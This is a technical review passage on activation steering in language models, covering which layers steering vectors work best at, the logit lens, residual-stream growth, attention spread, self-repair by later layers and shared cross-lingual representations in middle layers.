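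Billa distinguishes three regimes. If the flexible probe fails, the answer is not in the stream yet, and no steering method can work. If the flexible probe succeeds but the logit lens fails, the answer is present in a form the output layer cannot decode. Steering with a difference of means should then fail, though Billa suggests that amplifying a feature from a sparse autoencoder might work. If the logit lens also succeeds, a difference of means should work.

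The results of steering with differences of means largely fit this scheme. At layer 13, the middle of Gemma, the vector raised the probability of the target answer by 0.006 for arithmetic and by 0.000 for the other four types. At each type's best layer, the increase was between 0.084 and 0.350. Similarly, in the 16-layer model OLMo 2 1B, a vector for "Paris" changed nothing at layer 8, but at layer 13 it made the model complete "The capital of England is" with "Paris".

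Billa did not test other steering methods on these prompts, so the claims about what those methods can do in the first two regimes are predictions. It's also not always clear which regime layer 15, the middle layer, belongs to. Billa describes all five types as present but unreadable there. However, the flexible probe first passed 50% at layer 19 for word changes and layer 20 for analogies, which would put layer 15 in the first regime for both.

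To find out which concepts can be steered, Billa wrote 25 more sets of prompts. Each set has two answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood", with about 22 items per answer and the same four templates. This uniform design was necessary because a comparison of the original, less uniform types had given a rank correlation of only 0.18. In Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, a set's highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer correlated with its largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 of the new sets (23 in some models).

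Part of that correlation comes from concepts for which both numbers are near zero. Among sets with a logit-lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in Pythia and Gemma but stays at 0.84 or more in the other three models. These figures are rough because only 9 to 14 sets per model remain.

These correlations are about which concept to choose, not which layer. Within a single type of prompt in Gemma, logit-lens accuracy and steering effect correlate across layers at 0.72 to 0.87. Both rise with depth, and the pooled correlation is 0.51 after controlling for layer number. For choosing a layer, the lens adds little to a fixed rule. Always steering Gemma at layer 24, the second to last, gives at least 99% of the best possible effect for three of the five types, 92% for arithmetic and 79% for geography. Choosing the layer with the highest logit-lens accuracy gives at least 99%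 for all five, but only if the last layer is excluded, because accuracy for geography is highest there and steering fails.

Billa attributes the correlation to the direct route to the output. If the logit lens can already read "Paris" at some layer, the difference between prompts with and without that answer tends to point toward the word "Paris". Ignoring normalization, adding this difference, $v$, scaled by $\alpha$, raises the word's score by about $\alpha \, w \cdot v$ without further processing by later layers, where $w$ is the row of $W_U$ for "Paris". An exception to the correlation supports this explanation. For even and odd numbers, logit-lens accuracy reached 0.265, but the steering vector pointed more strongly toward over 13,000 other tokens than toward the target word, and it raised the target's probability by only 0.006.

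The direct route doesn't need an interval before the model chooses a word, and it works better the closer the residual stream is to that choice. In Qwen2.5-Omni, by contrast, steering toward joy peaked about four layers before the emotion word could be read with the logit lens. Billa's regimes imply that a difference of means would fail at layer 18, but it worked best there.

### Length of the output

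The two results may differ because they measure different kinds of output. A cheerful paragraph depends on many word choices, so the vector has to reach the layers that determine them, while the answer "Paris" only requires one word's score to rise. If so, the useful interval is in the middle layers for a disposition expressed over many words and near the last layers for a fact expressed in one.

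Experiments with free text fit the first half of this claim. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested steering across the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. Steering worked best around layer 26 for honesty and around layer 29 for compassion, at relative depths of about 0.33 and 0.37. With one of the methods, strong steering toward compassion at layers beyond 30 made the text much less coherent.

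But late layers aren't always the best place to steer, even when the output is short. In multiple-choice tests, where the model answers with a single letter, Hundia and colleagues found that the best layers for five dispositions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B were between 11 and 18, with one exception at layer 20. They also steered Qwen3.5 in free text, using vectors from the last token of the response. The best layers for corrigibility, hallucination and sycophancy were then 14 to 18, close to the multiple-choice range. However, the vectors differed between the two tests, and the scan left out layers 0 to 9.

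The multiple-choice results are still compatible with an interval before the model chooses an answer. Gupta and colleagues studied such questions in four models, including Llama 2 7B. The valid options rose to the top of the predictions in roughly the first half of the layers, and the models chose between them later. To check this without a lens, they copied the activation from a question about sentiment into a run on a question with the options A to D. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters, but when they copied it at a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". Layer 13 of Llama 2, where Raj found the best results for most dispositions, comes before the layers where the model does most of the choosing.

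Function vectors are a clearer counterexample. Their outputs are as short as Billa's, but Todd and colleagues found that the vectors fail when added in late layers. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) used a separate function vector for each prompt and found that the effect peaked about a third of the way through the model. A function vector represents a task, such as naming the capital of a given country, rather than an answer such as "Paris". Todd and colleagues infer that the model's middle layers have to carry out the task, which they can't do if the vector is added after them.

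### The same answer, steered in two ways

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, compared two interventions while keeping the output fixed. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B all 144 prompts of the form "Four months from January is", and scored only the twelve months as answers. The first intervention took the difference between the average activations at two month tokens, such as "February" minus "January", and added it at the token that named the starting month. The second took the difference between the last token's average activations for two different answers and added it at the last token.

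Changing the starting month or the number of months to add worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and changing the answer worked in the last third. The crossover came at nearly the same depth in two other tasks, which used weekdays and hours.

As with patching, changing the starting month has little effect once attention has copied it to the last token. Changing the answer works only in later layers, because the last token's averages for different answers hardly differ until the model has worked out the answer. The experiment shows that the best layers for the same output can move from the first part of a model to the last. But because Haim and McNamee changed both the vector's content and the token, it doesn't show how much of the shift comes from each change.

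They also suggest that the split explains differences between earlier studies, and they group Turner and colleagues' vectors with those made from the input. That would help explain why the "weddings" vector steered GPT-2-XL best at layer 6.

Individual features follow a similar pattern. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 sparse autoencoder features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of the layers mostly responded to particular input words, while features that reliably raised the probability of particular output words appeared in the last third. When they strengthened a layer 8 feature for "primary" as the model continued "She saw a", the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Strengthening a layer 22 feature for "hair" instead produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was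 a mess.

Features in the layers between these two groups scored low on both measures. Those layers could hold more abstract features, such as dispositions, but the low scores do not show that they do, or that such features steer well.

Trained vectors also have less strict limits on depth. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) used gradient descent to find the vector that best made Llama 3.1 8B give the right answers. With a trained vector at layer 16, the model averaged 83% accuracy over seven tasks, compared with 37% with a function vector. Trained vectors worked less well in late layers than in early ones, but unlike function vectors, they did not stop working beyond some depth.

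Yang and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the vectors themselves. A vector trained for layer 24 pointed toward words from the task, while one trained for layer 8 pointed toward unrelated tokens. The layers after layer 8 rotate the early vector until it points toward the task's words. So a vector can be effective long before the output layer could decode it. This is equally hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Billa's regimes and with the idea that a model can't be steered once it has settled on a word.

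| Study | What the vector represents | Output | Where steering works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haim and McNamee | part of the question | one word | first two-thirds |
| Todd and colleagues | a task | mostly one word | early and middle layers |
| Hundia and colleagues | a disposition | one letter | layers 11–18, once 20 |
| *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* | honesty or compassion | free text | layers 26–29 of 80 |
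| Wang and colleagues | an emotion | free text | layers 17–20 of 28 |
| Haim and McNamee | the answer | one word | last third |
| Billa | the answer | one word | about the last quarter |

The table suggests that the best layer depends more on what the vector represents than on how many words the model writes. A vector for a specific answer works in late layers, where the output layer can use it directly. A vector for a task or disposition has to be added before the layers that respond to it. This is an inference from separate experiments, which also differ in which tokens they steer and how they score the output.

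The experiments show that no single band of layers steers everything. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, Billa found the useful layers for one-word answers in about the last quarter, whereas Raj found the best layers for seven dispositions at relative depths of 0.39 to 0.70. Claim (a) can therefore hold for dispositions, and perhaps for tasks, but not for every concept that a vector can represent.

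None of these studies tested the same vector on both short and long outputs at every layer, so the effect of length alone is unknown. A suitable experiment would add a "Paris" vector at each layer in turn and measure both the probability that the next word is "Paris" and how much a generated travel story shifts toward that city. If length itself matters, the vector should affect the story most at an earlier layer than the one where it most affects the next word.

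## How an added vector is scaled, spread and corrected by later layers

The layers above the one we steer may be a second cause of control points. An added vector has to pass through them before it affects a word, and they can dilute it, carry it to other tokens or cancel it. If these effects depend mainly on depth, they would favor the same layers for every concept, as claim (c) requires.

### A formula for small changes

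Suppose we add $\alpha v_\ell$ to the last token's stream at layer $\ell$. Each later layer then receives a different stream and may compute a different update. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) tracks this layer by layer. Let $u_k(h)$ be the update that layer $k$ computes from the stream $h$, and let a prime mark the steered run. The change in the final stream is then exactly

$$h'_{L-1} - h_{L-1} = \alpha v_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1} \left[ u_k(h'_{k-1}) - u_k(h_{k-1}) \right]$$

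The first term is the added vector, which stays in the residual stream. The sum is the total change that the vector causes in the later layers' outputs.

For a small vector, there is a simpler approximation for the change in $z$, the model's scores for the possible next tokens:

$$\Delta z \approx \alpha \, J_\ell \, v_\ell$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how far we push and $v_\ell$ sets the direction. $J_\ell$ is the Jacobian from layer $\ell$ to the output, a table of slopes with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each entry of the stream. Each slope is the rate at which one token's score changes with one entry. The Jacobian depends on the text as well as the layer, and it is a product with one factor per later layer:

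$$J_\ell = W_U \, N \, (I + U_{L-1}) \cdots (I + U_{\ell+1})$$

Here $W_U$ is the output layer, $N$ is the slope of the final normalization, $I$ passes the vector on unchanged, and $U_k$ is the slope of layer $k$'s update. If $U_k$ turns the vector into a multiple of itself, layer $k$ amplifies the vector when the multiple is positive and cancels part of it when the multiple is negative. $U_k$ can also turn the vector in a new direction, for example from "name the capital" toward "Paris". Steering depends on a layer's response to one particular vector, which can differ greatly from its sensitivity averaged over all directions.

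*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that the approximation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the change. Doubling the added vector quadruples these terms. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) therefore uses the approximation only to choose candidate predictors, which it tests by experiment.

Many steering vectors are large. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* compared effective function vectors with the natural change at the same layer, which is the difference that correct examples in the prompt make compared with shuffled ones. The vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change in Qwen2.5 7B and 26 times as long in Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale where 1 is the effect of replacing the last token's residual stream after every remaining layer, the full vectors scored 0.54 in Qwen and 0.82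 in Llama, but 0.007 and 0.017 when shrunk to the length of the natural change.

If the effect were proportional to length, the shrunken vectors should score 0.007 and 0.032. Both values lie within the 95% intervals, but so does zero, so this comparison doesn't show whether the response is linear. A more direct supplementary experiment removed the part of each vector that should matter according to the formula, and the scores hardly changed, at 0.55 and 0.80. Another direction, which the formula implies should work equally well, scored only 0.10 and −0.14. The study treats these results as inconclusive because the vectors' lengths matched to about one part in 10,000 instead of the planned one in 100,000, but an error that small seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The formula is useful for distinguishing the ways later layers can change a vector, but it probably cannot predict the effect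 of a strong one.

### A fixed coefficient in a growing stream

The residual stream tends to get longer as layers add to it. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) derives this from the update rule:

$$\lVert h_k \rVert^2 = \lVert h_{k-1} \rVert^2 + 2\, h_{k-1} \cdot u_k + \lVert u_k \rVert^2$$

The last term is never negative, so even an update at right angles to the stream lengthens it. The stream shrinks only if an update points far enough against it. Growth varies between models. Over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analyzed, the stream grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma 2 2B and 4.4 in Qwen3 8B.

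The stream's growth in length matters because each layer normalizes the stream before using it. If a vector of length 10 is added at right angles to a stream of length 20, its relative strength is 0.5 and it turns the stream by about 27 degrees. If the stream has length 100, the relative strength is 0.1 and the turn is about 6 degrees.

A sweep with a fixed coefficient can therefore produce a peak even if all layers are equally good. In the hypothetical model below, the effect at every layer is twice the relative strength, up to a relative strength of 0.3. Above that, the text turns to nonsense and scores 0.

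| Layer | Stream length | Effect of adding length 5 | Effect of adding length 10 | Effect of adding length 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | **0.50** | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 45 | 0.22 | **0.44** | 0 |
| 20 | 70 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 25 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 | **0.50** |

The best layer moves from 5 to 15 to 25 as the coefficient grows. An experimenter who tried only vectors of length 10 would find a clear peak in the middle of the model, probably for every concept.

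Real sweeps look similar. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for steering the language in which a model answers, with 70 questions in each of 32 languages. A classifier checks whether the answer is in the target language, and a language model rates whether it is relevant to the question. With $F$ for the share of answers in the target language and $R$ for average relevance, the steering score is

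$$S = \frac{2FR}{F + R}$$

so a vector that produces fluent-looking nonsense in Swahili scores close to 0. The differences of means all have length 1, which makes the coefficient equal to the length added.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a coefficient of 1 was enough for scores above 80% at early layers. Later layers needed a larger coefficient, and with a coefficient of 5 the score peaked around layer 20. Strong steering badly damaged the coherence of the answers at early layers but not at late ones. *CLaS-Bench* suggests that later layers encode language in a more modular way, so steering there can change the language without disturbing much else. But the hypothetical model gives the same pattern without such modularity. Plotting the scores against the vector's strength relative to the stream would help to decide between the two explanations. If the curves for different layers then coincided, growth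 of the stream would be enough to explain the pattern.

A limited range of coefficients can also make late layers look impossible to steer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested features from sparse autoencoders in two Gemma 2 models. At layer 24 of the 26-layer model, steerability collapsed, which the paper attributes to the length of the stream there (about 188). At layer 36 of the 42-layer model, 46% of the features did not reach the threshold for successful steering with any coefficient tried. Both layers are close to the output, so having few layers left may be part of the reason.

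The usual remedy is to hold relative strength constant instead. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this for each token separately, by adding a vector whose length is a set fraction of the length of that token's stream. This makes layers easier to compare, but it gives later layers a larger direct contribution, because they receive longer vectors and the direct contribution depends on the vector's length relative to the final stream, not the stream at the layer where it is added. With a fixed coefficient, the direct contribution is the same at every layer, and only the response of the layers after the addition favors early steering.

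The growth of the residual stream cannot explain all of the differences between layers, because large differences also appeared in the scans that kept the added vector's relative strength equal.

### Angle and length

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of the residual stream. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated the two in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using data on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes detected these concepts from the direction alone almost as well as from the whole stream, but stayed near chance when given only the length. Steering these concepts therefore has to change the direction.

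A natural measure of that change is the cosine $\gamma$ of the angle between the steered stream and the concept's direction. For a vector at right angles to the original stream, it follows from relative strength:

$$\gamma = \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{1 + \eta^2}}$$

Relative strengths of 0.1 and 0.5 give cosines of 0.10 and 0.45. A cosine of 0.7, the highest that Aparin and Gaintseva tested, requires adding a vector about as long as the stream, and this addition makes the stream 40% longer.

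Aparin and Gaintseva then rotated each token's stream to a chosen cosine and varied only its length. At a cosine of 0.7, making the stream 20% longer lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the concept scores by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so a lower value means less damage. They conjecture that a strongly steered stream of the original length has too little room left for other information.

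Their results on length are not entirely consistent. Two methods that set the same cosine for every token and differed only in length caused very different amounts of damage. But shrinking the stream back to its original length after plain addition made little difference, although this too changes only the length. Each model was also steered at only one layer, 75% of the way up, so nobody knows yet whether the extra length helps as much in the middle layers.

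The study supports comparing layers by turning each token's residual stream through the same angle at each layer. Scaling the added vector to the stream's average length is a poor substitute in some models. In the Gemma model, the stream's length varies widely from prompt to prompt at most layers, so one coefficient can turn some tokens' streams much further than others.

### How a change reaches other tokens

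Only attention moves information between tokens. A vector added to a token at layer 10 can therefore affect later tokens from layer 11 on, while one added at the last layer can affect them only through the next word the model writes.

How much this matters depends on which tokens the experimenter steers. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) steered only the image tokens of LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. They made 50 vectors from random pairs of image classes. When they added a "pizza" vector to the image tokens for a photo of hay bales on a farm, the model described an outdoor picnic. Steering became less effective with depth, although probes could still read the image's class throughout the model.

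To find out why, they set all the image tokens' streams to zero at one layer at a time. At early layers this ruined the model's descriptions, but after layer 12 it hardly affected their coherence. By then, attention had apparently moved the image information needed for a description to the text tokens. Coherence is weak evidence for this, because a fluent description can still be wrong about the picture. Even so, the result supports the explanation that part of the late decline in Xing and colleagues' scan came from steering only the image tokens.

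When the vector is added to every token, steering relies less on attention to spread it, since each token already has its own copy. But attention still matters. An attention head sets how much weight each token gets and copies information from the tokens in proportion to those weights. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) added a refusal vector to all tokens at one layer in each of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. Holding the weights at their unsteered values reduced the effect of steering by only 9% on average, while doing the same with the copied information reduced it by 64%.

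So the vector worked mostly by changing what attention copies, and very little by changing which tokens it copies from. The 64% includes what a token copies from itself, so it doesn't measure spread between tokens alone. The results may also depend on the vector's strength. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) shows that a vector redirects attention whenever it shifts the scores of some tokens more than those of others, and that this happens more often as strength increases. Strong steering can damage a text by pulling attention away from tokens that the model needs.

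Vectors added near the output appear to work differently from those added earlier. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a vector for each layer to improve a model's reasoning, then compared how each one changed the final residual stream. The change from the last layer's vector was the least like the others, with a cosine similarity of about 0.21.

### Whether later layers undo a change

Later layers can weaken a vector in two ways. They can leave it in place but lengthen the stream around it, or they can add something that points against it. Only the second is correction. To tell them apart, one can measure how much of the vector is still present at a later layer $k$:

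$$p_k = \frac{(h'_k - h_k) \cdot v_\ell}{\alpha \lVert v_\ell \rVert^2}$$

A $p_k$ of 1 means that all of the added vector is still present. A lower value means that later layers have cancelled some of it, and a higher value means that they have amplified it. If only the residual stream grows, the vector's strength relative to the stream falls, but $p_k$ stays at 1.

*Stories in Space* reports the best-known observation of an added vector's effect fading. The experimenters added a happiness vector at layer 8 of Llama 3.1 8B and tracked its effect with happiness probes at later layers. The effect was clear at layer 8 but disappeared within a few layers. When they steered layers 7 to 14 together, it lasted to the output. They attribute the fading to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the disturbance.

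There are at least two other explanations. First, if the probes' directions rotate with depth, later probes could miss a vector that stayed in the stream unchanged. Second, steering eight layers adds much more in total than steering one, as it also did in Wang and colleagues' joy experiment. The probe experiment also used the probes' own weights as steering vectors, and these often steer poorly. Steering a single layer of the same model with differences of means was effective, which should not have happened if later layers removed every disturbance.

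Other evidence on fading is mixed. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which represent how far they have denoised a text. When that representation was changed at layer 6, probes in the final blocks gave nearly the same readings as in an undisturbed run, unless the change was extreme. By contrast, *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) made a change at layer 16 and found that the response was smooth and similar across layers 20, 24, 28 and 31.

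Model families may differ in how much they correct. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) altered the input text in six ways and measured how much of the resulting difference at layer 0 was gone by the last layer. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2 9B, 21 to 60% was gone. In Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 7B, the difference mostly grew with depth, and the share gone was at most 5%, except when words were replaced with others that sound the same, where it was about 35 to 40%. These figures are only a rough guide to steering because they come from altered text, but they give no reason to expect strong correction in the Llama family, where *Stories in Space* found fading.

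A function vector has to stay in place for many layers to have its effect. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it again at a later one. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late, at layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen or 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. If the model had quickly converted the vector into a different representation, the effect would have survived an earlier subtraction. The later layers evidently had not removed the vector either, because the effect still depended on it more than ten layers after it was added. Adding the vector only after the last layer had almost no effect, so it works mainly by changing what the layers in between compute.

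The idea of self-repair comes from experiments that remove parts of a model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) traces the idea's history. In GPT-2 small, a few attention heads supply the right name to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When researchers disable these heads, backup heads partly replace them, and heads that normally make the right name less likely have a weaker effect. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda later traced part of such compensation to normalization. Removing a component usually shortens the residual stream vector, so normalization scales up the contributions of the remaining components.

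According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, some heads always counteract what other heads write, even in an undisturbed model. Removing those other heads also removes what the counteracting heads respond to. If this is right, a model needs no special mechanism to detect a steering vector. The same heads would counteract an added vector that resembles what they normally oppose, and would barely counteract one that doesn't. The amount of correction would then depend on the vector's direction as well as the layer.

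### Recovery in the middle of an answer

Models sometimes recover from steering more visibly. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them toward an unrelated feature. In one case, steered toward a feature about body positions, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a much better answer, although the steering was still on.

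The steering strength for each feature was adjusted until first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Llama 3.3 70B then restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved in 3.8%. The rate of successful restarts was below 1% in Llama 3.1 8B and in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 answers. Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track when it went off topic raised its restart rate to 31.7%.

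McKenzie and colleagues looked for a mechanism by zeroing 26 autoencoder features that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Restarts fell from 7.4% to 5.5%. Disabling random features with similar activity did not reduce successful recoveries. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts happen without them.

The restarts mostly seem to be a reaction to the text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginnings to the same model without steering, it restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% in a matched test with steering. About 95% of the unsteered restarts led to a better answer, but only about half of the steered ones did. A model can evidently detect that an answer has gone wrong from the text alone, without a disturbance in its activations.

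The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. Steered answers scored 8.7 for relevance when they started from nothing, 30.4 when they continued from an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 when they followed the model's own correction. So relevant text explains about half of the improvement. The correction may be a better reminder of the question than an ordinary passage is, or the model may also be countering the steering internally.

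This kind of recovery happens from word to word rather than from layer to layer, so it could weaken steering in long answers at any depth. It can't have affected Raj's scans or those of Ali and colleagues, because a multiple-choice answer is too short for a restart. It is also too rare to affect most free-text results. Little is known about whether it depends on depth. McKenzie and colleagues steered most models at only one layer, between 41 and 62% of the way up. In the largest Gemma model, they tried layers at 48% and 74% and chose the one at 48% because recoveries were more common there.

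### Whether these effects add up to a middle peak

Steering often fails near the output because few layers remain to spread the added vector and act on it. This doesn't explain why steering would also fail at early layers. With a fixed coefficient, early layers should even respond more, because the residual stream has a smaller norm there. Another factor must therefore weaken steering at early layers if it works best in the middle. When a sweep doesn't scale the coefficient to the stream's norm, that factor can be a vector that is too large relative to the early stream. When it does, the main candidate is that later layers correct for the added vector.

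The layer where adding a vector has the most effect depends on more than correction by later layers. Suppose only layers 14 to 20 turn a vector into behavior, and each layer cancels a share $q$ of what remains of it. The table shows the effect of adding the same vector at different layers, as a share of the maximum.

| Layer where we add the vector | No correction ($q = 0$) | Each layer cancels 10% ($q = 0.1$) |
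|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 17 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

If later layers did not correct an added vector, it would work equally well at every layer up to 13. Correction makes layer 13 the best place to add it, because that is just before the layers that use it. If sentiment depended on layers 22 to 26 instead, its best layer would be 21. Concepts would share a best layer only if the same layers used them, so correction can narrow a control point to fewer layers but probably cannot create one.

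Several results suggest that correction by later layers is not the main reason early steering fails. Todd and colleagues' function vectors and Yang and colleagues' trained vectors both worked at early layers, so when a difference-of-means vector fails there, the problem may be the vector itself. Correction also doesn't explain the differences between model families. Stronger correction should push the best layer later, but the band of effective layers is later in Qwen2.5 7B than in Llama and Mistral, even though all three models corrected very little in the experiment with altered text.

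Better measurements could settle much of this. To isolate scaling, researchers could repeat a sweep with the angle matched at every layer, and again with equal damage to ordinary text. To isolate correction, they could add the same vector at each layer in turn and record $p_k$ at every later layer, so that a poor early vector would not be mistaken for a corrected one. Comparing the last token with all tokens would show how much of the late decline comes from spread. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) introduces networks whose layers work on a stream of fixed length, which removes growth altogether. If steering with a fixed coefficient still peaked in the middle of such a network, the growth of the stream could not be the cause.

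## What effective layers have in common

A third proposed cause of control points is that the middle layers represent concepts in a form common to different wordings, languages and types of input. Experimenters derive a steering vector from one set of texts and add it to the model's activations on others, so it can work only if the concept has roughly the same direction in both. Early layers are close to the wording of the input, and late layers to the wording of the output. If the layers in between represent meanings in a common form, one vector could work in many contexts, and this could be true of many concepts at once.

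For pairs of texts with and without a concept, we can write the difference between the activations of pair $i$ as

$$d_i = s + c_i$$

Here $s$ is the part that all pairs share, and $c_i$ is the part specific to the context, which averages out to zero. The difference of means is then $s$, and it describes the concept well in any one text only if the $c_i$ are small. If steering works because the pairs share $s$, each concept should steer best at the layers where $s$ is largest relative to the $c_i$. To explain control points, these layers would also have to be the same for unrelated concepts.

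### One meaning in several languages and notations

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that a model maps different kinds of input into one shared space, works on them there, and then converts the result into the right kind of output. They took the name from a theory of human semantic memory. To test the idea, they ran 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations through versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Baichuan 2 and BLOOM with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At each layer, they compared the last token's vectors:

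$$g_\ell = \text{mean} \cos(\text{translations}) - \text{mean} \cos(\text{unrelated sentences})$$

The second term is necessary because the streams of two unrelated texts can have high cosine similarity. Translations were more similar to each other than unrelated sentences were, most clearly in the middle layers. This was also true in BLOOM, whose training data has no dominant language.

Arithmetic gave a similar result at a somewhat different depth. "5+3" and its exact translation, "five plus three", had similar vectors, and expressions with the same value, such as "5+3" and "two plus six", were more similar than expressions with different values. The advantage of exact translations was high in the early-middle layers but then fell almost to zero. Even in this first set of experiments, the depth of greatest sharing depended on the type of input.

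Wu and colleagues also applied the logit lens to Llama 3 as it read 1,000 passages of Chinese. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the English translation of the next token scored higher than the Chinese token. When Baichuan 2, which learned mainly from Chinese, processed English text, the text passed through a stage closer to Chinese. They also changed the shared representation using one kind of input while the model processed another, and the output changed as expected, so the model does use the shared representation.

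These results show that whole sentences with the same meaning have similar vectors, which is weaker than showing that a concept has the same direction in both languages. Suppose a joyful sentence and its translation differ by a vector of length $\varepsilon$, and so do a neutral sentence and its translation. If we compute a joy vector in each language by subtracting the neutral sentence's vector from the joyful one's, the two joy vectors can differ by up to $2\varepsilon$. They are guaranteed to be close only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with their length, and translations can have a higher cosine similarity than unrelated sentences even when it isn't.

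Most steering scans also stay within one language. Raj's vectors and test questions all used the same multiple-choice format, so sharing between English and Chinese can't directly explain why the vectors worked best at layer 13. At most, such sharing could be a sign that the middle layers also ignore smaller differences in wording. Qwen2.5 would be a good test, since its best steering layers come later than Llama's. If sharing is the cause, representations of translations should also be most similar at a later depth in Qwen2.5 than in Llama.

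Another way to test for a shared form is to take features that a model uses in one language and strengthen them in another. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*. They collected problems that a model solved in English but not in, for example, Korean. They then looked for sparse autoencoder features that were the most active feature at some point in the English solutions but at no point in the Korean ones. They left out the more common half, which probably reflect general writing patterns, and the rarest tenth. They strengthened the rest at layer 20 while the model worked on problems in Korean.

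Of the 28 features selected for Korean in Gemma, 25 also responded to Korean text, though typically less strongly than to English. One peaked at 63.6 in English and 28.0 in Korean. Strengthening the selected features raised Gemma's accuracy on 311 mathematics problems from 49.2% to 52.4% in Korean, from 48.2% to 51.8% in Vietnamese and from 48.2% to 49.2% in Thai. These gains amount to only 10, 11 and 3 more problems, and strengthening the same number of random features raised accuracy in Vietnamese slightly more, to 52.3%.

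The reverse experiment gives stronger evidence. When Song and colleagues suppressed the features selected for Korean while Gemma worked in English, accuracy fell from 56.9% to 50.2%, compared with 55.1% for random features. So the model uses these features in English, and most of them are also active in Korean. But they steered only layer 20 (relative depth 0.49 in Gemma and 0.74 in Qwen), for which trained autoencoders were available, so we can't tell from their results whether other layers share fewer features.

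### More dimensions between texts, fewer within one

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied the shape of a model's representations without choosing a concept to look for. They estimated the intrinsic dimension at each layer, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the representations of texts differ. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although each point on it has three coordinates.

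The estimate comes from distances between neighbors. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows like $r^d$. If $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbor, then

$$\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k} \approx 2^{1/d}, \qquad d \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\ln (r_{2k}/r_k)}$$

If the 20th neighbor is typically 41% farther away than the 10th, the dimension is about 2. If it is only 3.5% farther away, the dimension is about 20.

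Cheng and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last token's vectors across 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and other sources. They used OPT 6.7B, Llama 3 8B, Pythia 6.9B, OLMo 7B and Mistral 7B, which all have 32 layers. The intrinsic dimension was only in the tens, although each vector has 4,096 entries. It was high from about layer 17 to layer 23 in OPT, and from about layer 6 or 7 to about layer 20 in the other four models. It rose again near the end in all five, and this second rise was smaller than the first in every model except OLMo.

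When the words were shuffled, the dimension stayed low throughout, and untrained models had no peak. The peak therefore depends on what the model has learned about language. Passages that were nearest neighbors at the peak were often far apart at the first layer, so similarity at the peak no longer depended mainly on the input tokens. Around the peak, representations also began to work well for other tasks, and one model's representations could be used to predict another's. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the peak marks the first full abstraction of the input.

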